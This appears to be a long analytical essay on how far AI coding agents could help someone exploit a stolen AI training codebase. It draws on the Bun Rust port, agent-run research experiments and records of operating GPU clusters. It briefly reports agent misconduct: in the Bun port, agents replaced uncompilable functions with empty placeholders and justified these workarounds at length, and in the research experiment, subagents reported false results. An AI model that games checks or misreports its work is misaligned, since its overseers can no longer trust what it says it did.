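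Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice or too early, the program may crash. Bun had many such bugs, and Rust's compiler rejects a lot of them before the program can run. Sumner thought a port by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not fix or add anything else. He says the Bun team would never have done it.

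### How the agents did the work

Sumner chose a mechanical port, in which each Zig file became a Rust file with the same structure, and left improvements for later. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide matching patterns in Bun's Zig code to patterns in Rust. Agents then went through every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory had to last. Rust requires this information, but Zig code doesn't include it. Other agents challenged the answers, and Sumner read the result.

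He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. The port used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops in Claude Code. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or fixed code, two more reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

In one case, the new code passed a pipe to a library to close. The library closes it a moment later, but Rust would have freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake.

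Up to 64 agents worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The code didn't work at first, and the agents divided up the roughly 16,000 errors that the compiler reported. Next they got the program to start, then to run each of its commands, and then to pass its tests, first on one machine and later on all six platforms that Bun supports. Two days after the first run on Bun's automated test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, when every test passed on every platform. He had not removed or skipped any tests, and he checked that they were running.

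The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Assuming an engineer costs $300,000 a year, three engineer-years would cost $900,000, so the port cost a little under a fifth as much. The labour saving is much larger, about a hundredfold, if Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years is right and the port took only 11 days of one person's time.

The port's cost also includes some work done after the merge. The team put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review and set up a program that feeds Bun's parsers random input around the clock. The first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, according to its release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026). That version also contained a lot of unrelated work, so only some of those weeks were spent on the port.

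### What went wrong

Two minutes into the main run, the agents began to undo each other's work, because several of them were using Git commands that affect everyone's files. Sumner banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiles, agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases he changed the instructions and let the agents redo the code. The machine also crashed several times, because some of the tests fill the disk or start thousands of processes.

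Sumner counts 19 known regressions (faults the old version didn't have) and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, one kind of internal check always runs the code inside it, but the Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users receive. In one place the code inside the check was necessary, so Bun's development server failed to reload some pages after an edit. The fault didn't appear in the version developers use for debugging.

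Outsiders also found problems. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of an online discussion two days after the merge, describes a function that let ordinary Rust code point at memory that was no longer valid, which Rust is supposed to prevent. The fault appeared only in particular patterns of use, so somebody had to test for it deliberately. According to *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of code changes, the team added checks with Miri, a tool that detects such faults, in the week of the merge.

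The release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list at least 13 more faults as regressions in 1.4.0, including web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less that timed out too early. It is unclear from the notes whether the port caused any of them, and 1.4.0 had also replaced a memory allocator and rewritten how Bun handles streams of data. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) lists fixes for two further regressions but traces both to 1.4.1, so the port did not cause them.

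But Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, checked one of them by running the same script on both versions. The Zig version passed 900 mebibytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version never used more than about 118 in 4,096 rounds. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy. So the port works in a product that many people use every day, while there is no such evidence for Claw Code.

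### What Sumner had that a thief may lack

Sumner, who directed the port, wrote the first version of Bun himself. That version began as a line-by-line port of another tool from Go to Zig, so he had done this kind of work by hand. But many of the interventions he describes involved managing agents, and any good engineer could have noticed that agents were overwriting each other's files or leaving functions empty. His knowledge of Bun probably mattered more when he wrote the guide and compared the two versions side by side. One case isn't enough to tell how much worse someone unfamiliar with the code would have done.

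The agents don't seem to have needed unusually tidy code to work from, either. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) says that during Sumner's early years in the Zig community, his habit of jumping into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve led to mediocre engineering. Kelley created Zig, the language Sumner had just abandoned.

A faithful port also requires little understanding of why the code was written as it was. The agents could copy a strange setting without knowing why it was there, as long as the program still behaved the same way. This suits a thief who wants the program exactly as it is, but it helps less if the thief later wants to change it. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, so his team kept what Naur would call its theory of the program. Thieves who didn't understand the original wouldn't understand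 the translation either.

A thief who copies a repository usually gets its tests, but Bun's were unusually well suited to checking a port. They are written in TypeScript and check the program's behavior from outside, so they ran on the Rust version without translation. In many projects, the tests are written in the same language as the program and call its internal functions directly. Agents would have to translate those tests too, and could make the same mistake in the code and the tests. Tests may also depend on services that the thief doesn't have. An AI developer's tests may also be unreliable, judging by the former OpenAI engineer's account of automated checks that broke often.

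The Bun team also released the port as a preview. Users who tried it on real projects ran into faults that the tests had missed, which they could report and the team could fix. A thief has only their own group to find such faults.

### Why the tests mattered so much

One of Bun's tests is an example of a good correctness check. It gives the program a settings file with 25,000 nested tables and checks that it returns an error message. The Rust version needed less memory for this and read the file without an error. The test failed after 2.9 seconds, and its report gave the file, the line, the expected result and the actual one. The new behaviour was arguably better, so somebody had to decide whether to change the program or the test.

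An agent can act on a report like that without knowing anything else about Bun, so Sumner could put the work in a loop that ran about 100 test files, gave each failure to an agent, had other agents review the fix, and started again. On Linux, the full suite makes 1,386,826 comparisons in 60,624 tests.

The speed of the checks matters as much as their coverage here. An agent can try 1,000 fixes in 50 minutes if each check takes three seconds, but only 26 in a year if the only check is a two-week training run.

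Even Bun's test suite missed errors, because a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. One agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests never came near that limit, but some real projects reached it and Bun crashed.

### A fault that only makes the model worse

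Much of an AI developer's training code can also be checked quickly. A test can confirm in seconds that a data filter removes the right documents or that a saved model reloads unchanged. But the most important result is the quality of the finished model, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how good it should be.

Consider an invented fault in the loss, the number that measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Training adjusts the model to reduce it. One step often uses several batches of text, because they don't all fit in a chip's memory at the same time. Suppose that the first batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and the second has 900 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The correct average counts every token equally:

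(100 × 2.0 + 900 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 2.9

A faulty port averages each batch separately and then averages the two results, which gives 2.5. Each token in the short batch now affects the model nine times as much as each token in the long one.

Nothing crashes, and the loss still falls during training, because the adjustments are still roughly right. In pretraining the fault might do no harm, since developers usually fill every batch to the same length. In post-training, example replies can be one word or several pages long, and the model would learn too much from the short ones. It might end up slightly worse at long answers, and the thief might blame the data.

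A careful thief could catch this with little effort by running the original and the port for one step with the same model and batches. One would give 2.9 and the other 2.5. But the thief must first get the original to run somewhere. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the results will rarely match exactly even when the port is right, and the thief has to decide how large a difference to ignore.

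A fault in the order of the data would pass that test. Suppose hardware failures split a long run into ten equal stretches, each covering a tenth of the training text. After each failure, the original code continues through the same shuffled list, while the port reshuffles everything and starts from the beginning. Each document then has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of never appearing, and many others appear two or three times. Because each step is correct and each batch looks like a fair sample, the thief has no obvious reason to suspect that the model was trained on only about 65% of the available text.

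A test that simulates a few restarts and counts the documents would find this fault in seconds, and a coding assistant might well suggest one. But somebody still has to decide what to test, which Bun's agents never had to do because the tests already existed.

Without a specific test, the thief has to compare finished models, whose scores vary by chance. Suppose the scores of identical small runs have a standard deviation of half a point, and the faulty average lowers the score by half a point. By a standard calculation, the thief would need about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $10,000 a run, the 32 runs would cost $320,000, nearly twice the price of the tokens for porting Bun. These small runs wouldn't reveal the data-order fault if they finished without a restart.

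### A C compiler and a copy of Next.js

The cost of rebuilding a program limits what a thief can gain by stealing its code. Two projects from February 2026 give an idea of how far assistants have cut that cost. In both, agents worked from a description of behaviour or from tests rather than translating an existing program.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families. A developer's summary with the same title (2026) adds that it can also compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. Carlini couldn't fix all of the compiler's limitations. For instance, it can't produce the 16-bit code that x86 processors need when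 they start up.

The agents worked unsupervised and without internet access. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* stresses that unsupervised work succeeds only when the program that checks each task is nearly perfect. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026) summarizes Lattner's review as suggesting that agents will take over much of the work of rewriting and translating programs, while design and judgment become more important.

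The second project copied the interface of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, reports that one engineer at the internet company Cloudflare did this with an AI model for about $1,100. The copy, called vinext, is meant to run existing Next.js websites without changes. It covers 94% of the Next.js 16 interface, according to *Cloudflare — How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (2026), a summary on a software-design wiki. It passes more than 2,000 tests, many of which came from Next.js's own test suite. Faulkner says some customers already use it for live websites, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) notes that Cloudflare calls it experimental and untested at scale.

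| | Bun | C compiler | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Original source and its tests | The C language and programs written in it | Public interface and many original tests |
| Size | About 1 million lines added | 100,000 lines | 94% of the Next.js 16 interface |
| Cost of tokens | $165,000 | $20,000 | $1,100 |
| Known gaps | 19 regressions, since fixed | No 16-bit x86 code | 6% of the interface, untested at scale |

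The compiler cost about 20 cents a line and the Bun port about 16. The agents used different models at different prices, so the comparison is crude, but writing a program from scratch doesn't seem to have cost much more per line than translating one.

### Whether cheap rebuilding makes theft pointless

AI coding assistants probably make stolen code unnecessary for copying some programs. If Bun's source had been secret, a rival could still have read its documentation, watched how it behaved and used the public test suite of Node.js, an older program that Bun imitates. Bun 1.4 passes 3,743 of that suite's test files. With those tests and perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars of tokens, a rival might build something useful without the stolen code. The copy would probably have gaps, as vinext does, but the rival would not risk prosecution for theft.

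Both rebuilds were easier than most would be. Cloudflare's engineer could use tests that the Next.js team had written over years, which contain much of what the team had learned. C has a published standard and several open-source compilers, which Claude had very likely seen in training. A company's private system has no public test suite and often no public description, so its rivals would have to work out what it should do before an agent could build it. The $1,100 doesn't include the cost of that work.

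Even so, cheap rebuilding probably removes much of the reason to steal code whose job is well understood. In an AI developer's repository, such code might include log viewers, much of the data-processing code and a good part of the serving code.

The argument fails when the code contains findings that a rebuilder wouldn't know to look for. Suppose a laboratory tries 200 changes to its training method and five of them help. Testing each change costs $20,000 in labour and $30,000 in compute, so the search costs $10 million. The five successful changes might take a few hundred lines of code. Agents could write those lines for almost nothing, but only if the person using them already knew which five changes to make.

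Suppose assistants cut the labour to a fifth. A rival that repeats the search pays $34,000 for each of the 200 tests, or $6.8 million. A thief with the code tests only the five changes, to confirm that they work on the new system, and pays $170,000. Before assistants, the rival would have paid $10 million and the thief $250,000. Theft now saves less money, but the rival still pays 40 times as much as the thief. The rival may also do worse, because the right five ideas may not be among the 200 it tries.

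The thief's advantage also shrinks if the findings get out in other ways. A rival that hears, or reads in a publication, that a certain change works can skip most of the search without seeing any code. A copy of the code is most valuable for findings that nobody discusses outside the company, such as an odd value for one setting.

Easier rebuilding may therefore change what a thief takes. Porting a whole training system requires checking a lot of unfamiliar code for faults like the wrong average. A rival with capable engineers could instead copy the settings and the records of past experiments, and have agents add the useful changes to a system it already understands. In that case, only a few of the thousands of files might be useful.

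## AI agents given open research questions

A stolen training codebase reflects its owner's decisions up to the day of the theft. Improving it further requires choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. Companies employ experienced researchers to do this. If agents could supply the same judgment, a small group could keep improving a stolen system without hiring such people.

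Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this judgment directly. They gave an agent the main question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

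### Two questions and six days

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with several companies' models. Each agent had $3,000 for calls to the model, credit for renting GPUs, and access to the web. The researchers gave it five days, which they later extended to six.

The first question was whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its weights, so that shifting the weights in one direction could, for example, make the model more cheerful. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not for harmless changes in the data.

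The agents did the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, managed rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent working on TabPFN traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a repeat experiment later seemed to reverse its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of the work) reported false results in five cases, and the main agent caught all of them. The researchers had to patch one bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

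### What the graders objected to

The literature searches impressed the graders, and the agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own, but the graders rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the paper on personality two points out of six, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the paper on TabPFN one.

Africa thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand and measured them badly. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so a high count might only show that the model had learned the vocabulary. The agent conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method that steers the model's internal activity while it runs. Africa couldn't see what practical problem the new approach solved.

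In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found none that beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen knew from experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the agent didn't compare it with the published methods there. The agent had also written its own version of one of those methods instead of using the public code, and Nguyen wanted to know whether that version performed as well as the original.

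### Dropping ideas too early

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the test showed nothing. They then did the same with safer ideas. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. That agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never went back to them, despite having more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

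The agents could send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewing subagent, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The reviews included many of the graders' objections alongside minor complaints, but the agents treated them all as about equally important and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A person who could tell which objection was fatal might have told the agents to start again, so one such person could help a thief more than many additional agents would.

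Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the model or the harness was at fault. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset whose contents had shifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best idea at a larger scale. Like the first agent, it made no new contribution.

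### How much two papers can prove

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. It would take 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%. However, neither paper came close to being accepted, and a third run with a different model failed in similar ways.

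The design also leaves some doubt, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

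Nobody gave the same questions to people who were new to them. The original researchers spent months on their papers and used far more computing power than the agent. An engineer with six days might also have written a poor paper, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent compares with someone a thief could hire.

### What the owner's choices tell a thief

The owner of a stolen codebase has already answered many of the research questions that a thief would otherwise face. If the code that produces the company's models uses a training method, somebody probably tested it and found that it helped. The agents in the experiment had no such evidence for their own ideas.

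In an invented example, 2.5% of new ideas improve a model, as in the earlier case of five successful changes out of 200, and 80% of the changes that the owner kept improve it. A small test detects a real improvement half the time and reports one 10% of the time when there is none. If the test finds no improvement, a new idea has about a 1.4% chance of working (0.0125 / 0.89), so dropping it is sensible. A change that the owner kept still has a 69% chance of working (0.40 / 0.58). An agent that dropped it after one weak test, as these agents dropped their own ideas, would probably be discarding a stolen improvement.

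A thief could put this in the agent's instructions, but the agents followed their instructions less and less as the days passed. For example, they exceeded the page limit, and one never used the paid review the researchers had given it. The owner's choices are also weaker evidence when the thief has different chips or data.

### Tasks closer to a thief's

Exploiting a stolen codebase is much more like rerunning someone else's research from their files than answering an open question. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. However, a thief may not have the data.

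Adapting stolen training code to other hardware resembles a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic set the goal and the checks in advance, whereas a thief would get some checks with the repository and have to write the rest.

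Agents have also done well at improving a training method when people defined the problem. In an Anthropic experiment, they tried to close the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, according to the agency Winsome Marketing. People wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed the experiments. But the results didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a thief who wants to build a frontier model needs methods that work at that scale.

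### Measurements inside the laboratories

The largest records of agents doing research come from the companies that sell them. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

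OpenAI doesn't describe these interventions. If researchers usually just approved a step or told the agent to continue, any competent engineer could do the same for a thief. If they told the agent, for example, which dataset was corrupt, the thief would need that knowledge too. Suppose 55 of 100 successful tasks needed help and a thief's engineers could provide the right help for only half of those. About 72 tasks would then succeed. The thief would also lose time on the other 28 and might not notice that they had failed.

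One OpenAI finding is more encouraging for a thief, because it suggests that agents can replace some of the conversations with colleagues that a thief can't have. Coding agents have become good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, and researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. But these agents work where all the systems are running and may have internal documents that a thief lacks. The drop in questions also doesn't prove that the agents' answers were right.

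Anthropic published a different measure the same month, an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI, which rated over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. At level 3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, and that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where no human is involved. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

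A task counts as led by Claude even if the supervisor did nothing but recognize that the result looked wrong. The supervisor works at Anthropic and can ask whoever wrote the code. If a thief gave an agent the same task, it might rank at a lower level, or the agent might finish it with an error that nobody notices. So both companies' figures probably overstate what an outsider would get from the same agents.

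Supervision also takes a lot of time. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A thief could run more agents to keep a few engineers busy, but the engineers would take longer to answer each question because they don't know the system.

According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. The best outside check so far is a METR study published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

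Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace for Anthropic's model development. METR attributed roughly 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research, and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Some employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR (2026) had warned in a May review of an Anthropic risk report that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate. METR also cautioned that its new estimate may be too high because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

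Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, the way a company uses its agents is itself worth stealing. The repository may contain some of that know-how, such as instructions for agents and scripts that grade their work.

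### How quickly agents are improving

Agents may soon gain the research judgment they lack. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February, and its share grew at least 26-fold in six months. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) If the odds of Claude leading a given piece of work rose by the same factor again over the next six months, its share would be about 92% in February 2027.

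This extrapolation may greatly overestimate the pace of progress. A task counts only when it crosses from level 3 to level 4, so a modest improvement can move many tasks across at once if they were just below the threshold. The remaining tasks may be further below it. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could by default accelerate further.

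Progress in judgment is hard to measure. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write, but a decision to stop a failing experiment takes one sentence, so the amount of text is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a more direct test, in which Anthropic showed Claude models research sessions up to the point where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5.

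Every session in that test included a human mistake, so the models only had to improve on a bad decision. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and gets ten wrong. At 64%, a model would improve about six of them. If it also chose worse than the researcher in one in ten of the other 90, it would spoil nine good decisions. The model would be useful to a thief as a second opinion only if somebody could tell which of its suggestions to follow.

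Better judgment by agents would also make rebuilding cheaper, because a rival could find the useful changes with fewer experiments. In the earlier example with cheaper labour, a rival spent $6.8 million testing 200 ideas, while a thief spent $170,000 testing the five that worked. If agents chose ideas well enough to find the same five in 50 tests, the rival would spend $1.7 million, and the thief's saving would fall from about $6.6 million to $1.5 million.

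## Running a frontier-scale training system

Operating the training system is the last of a thief's four jobs. In the hypothetical example of exploitation costs, it took 30 engineer-months however little work the other three required. Even if agents choose good experiments, somebody still has to keep each large run going until it finishes. How much of this work assistants can take over depends on how much of the necessary skill the owner has written down or built into the software.

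### Thousands of chips in step

A frontier-scale run trains one of the largest current models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months. Engineers split the model and the training text among the GPUs. In each step, every GPU works through its share and then exchanges gradients with the others. Gradients are numbers that show which way each weight should move. The GPUs update the weights and start the next step together, so they all wait for the slowest.

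A GPU that breaks down usually stops the whole run. To limit the lost work, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue. After a failure, the engineers swap out the bad machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since it was saved.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. If each GPU fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure every 30 minutes, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*. In practice, Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) reported a failure every 18 minutes in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Restarting took up to ten minutes, which could leave only eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

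Meta divided the GPUs into replicas, each holding a complete copy of the model spread over thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline and the others continue. The returning replica loads a recent checkpoint and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which the exchange brings it level with the rest. The stall fell to three minutes and effective training time rose to 80%. At $2 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $4.8 million a day, so the improvement is worth about $1.7 million a day. A thief who found such a system in a stolen repository would get a good deal of operating experience as running code, although Meta has published this method.

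Small runs are much easier to look after. At the same failure rate per GPU, a 2,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 15 hours, which a few engineers could handle by hand.

### What developers have recorded

Meta's OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, is an unusually well-documented early case. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service.

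The loss also diverged at times, shooting up instead of falling. The team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They learned to choose a checkpoint where the loss scaler, a multiplier that keeps tiny gradients from rounding to zero, was still at least 1. Early in training, they also found that lowering the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 made the run more stable, so the 0.3 in the earlier invented example matches a value used in a real run. The team also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

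Meta released the team's logbook with the code, so anyone who copied the repository got both. The logbook has 114 pages and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one about every three hours, as *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) recounts. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, which lost only 3% to 5% of its time. The two counts may define interruptions differently, but part of the drop came from Meta's engineers dealing with particular failure modes and aggressively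 removing malfunctioning GPUs. Faulty GPU computation, previously the most common reason for interruptions, then fell to fourth place.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published similar records. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time training. In 19 large jobs, removing a machine that the monitoring software had flagged resolved 33% of failures. Trying again resolved another 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%. The software applies these remedies by fixed rules, without anyone understanding the cause.

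ByteDance's engineers also stop runs deliberately. About 17% of the incidents in their table were manual restarts to change code or data. Pretraining goes through up to five stages with different data mixtures, and the engineers keep tuning the code throughout. A thief who copies the repository gets the latest settings and has to reconstruct from the change history which settings applied at each stage.

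### Wrong numbers without an error message

Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that the effect can look like harmless noise or make the loss spike and the model diverge. In the experiments, recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update largely prevented the damage, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

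On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. The team traced all 37 to seven machines, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, so the engineers worked out which server held them and tested it. At ByteDance, finding one such fault took more than eight hours of stress testing.

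ByteDance has since automated the search. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, sometimes corrupts its results. The software first splits the machines into six groups of four by number (0–3, 4–7 and so on) and has each group repeat a small version of the training job. The group with machines 12 to 15 gives a bad result, so one of those four is faulty. The software then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that it corrupts its results again during the test.

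An engineer who has never seen a corrupted run might not think of this test, but would have it ready to use after stealing ByteDance's code. The code doesn't help much with knowing when to suspect corruption, beyond alarms for obvious signs such as a fivefold jump in the loss.

### One slow machine at Tencent

*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Tencent, another Chinese technology company, handled a fault in a job on about 10,000 GPUs. Their monitoring system, also called ARGUS, records how long each GPU takes for each phase of a step and compares GPUs doing the same work.

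The first alarm came when the time per step rose from about 30 seconds to more than 90. Nothing had crashed, but the run was wasting about two-thirds of its computing power, or roughly $13,000 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. ARGUS then found eight GPUs that took 5.7 times as long as the others to finish one phase of the calculation.

Meanwhile, a separate monitoring system reported that a network port was down on one of the affected machines. The operations staff thought this was the cause and scheduled a network repair. The slowdown did spread through the network, because the eight slow GPUs belonged to a group of 32 that had to exchange data before continuing, and delays in that group held up other GPUs. But the slow phase involved no communication, so the machines themselves had to be computing slowly. Training returned to normal speed as soon as the engineers replaced the machines.

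| Step | In the code | Resting on experience |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that steps are slow | Alarm rules | Little |
| Find the slow GPUs | Comparison software, with a table of which GPUs do the same work | Little |
| Weigh the network alert | The alert itself | Deciding whether it is the cause or a symptom |
| Identify the real cause | Timings for each phase | Seeing what a delay without communication implies |
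| Replace the machines and restart | Restart procedure | Deciding to overrule the first diagnosis |

A good assistant could probably do the fourth step, since the inference follows from knowing what each phase does. Zhou and colleagues have now published the reasoning, so this case may be in a future model's training data. But two groups at Tencent reached different diagnoses, and someone had to choose between them while the run was losing money.

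Another Tencent job, on about 4,000 GPUs, set off no alarm, and the engineers noticed only that it was slower than they expected. One GPU took 173 milliseconds for a phase that took the other GPUs 92, but images of different shapes can change the timing by a factor of two or three, so the software couldn't treat the gap as abnormal. A thief running unfamiliar code wouldn't know what speed to expect unless the repository included old benchmark results.

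### Deciding whether to stop

A strange reading doesn't always mean that something is wrong. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among people who trained that OpenAI model, quotes one of them as saying that when things looked really bad, they turned out fine about half the time. In another case, the run crashed only once in every hundred or thousand steps. The crashes were easy to dismiss, but the team kept looking for the cause. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* mentions a rare bug in torch.sum, a basic function for adding numbers, that caused silent errors and took a lot of debugging.

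In a hypothetical run on 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, stopping for a ten-hour investigation costs $400,000. Ignoring a real fault spoils the next 72 hours of training, which costs $2.88 million. Stopping is therefore cheaper on average if more than about one in seven such alarms is real. If only one in ten is real, ignoring an alarm costs $288,000 on average, so the engineers should carry on. Experienced operators have a rough idea which kinds of alarm are real often enough to justify stopping, but newcomers have to guess.

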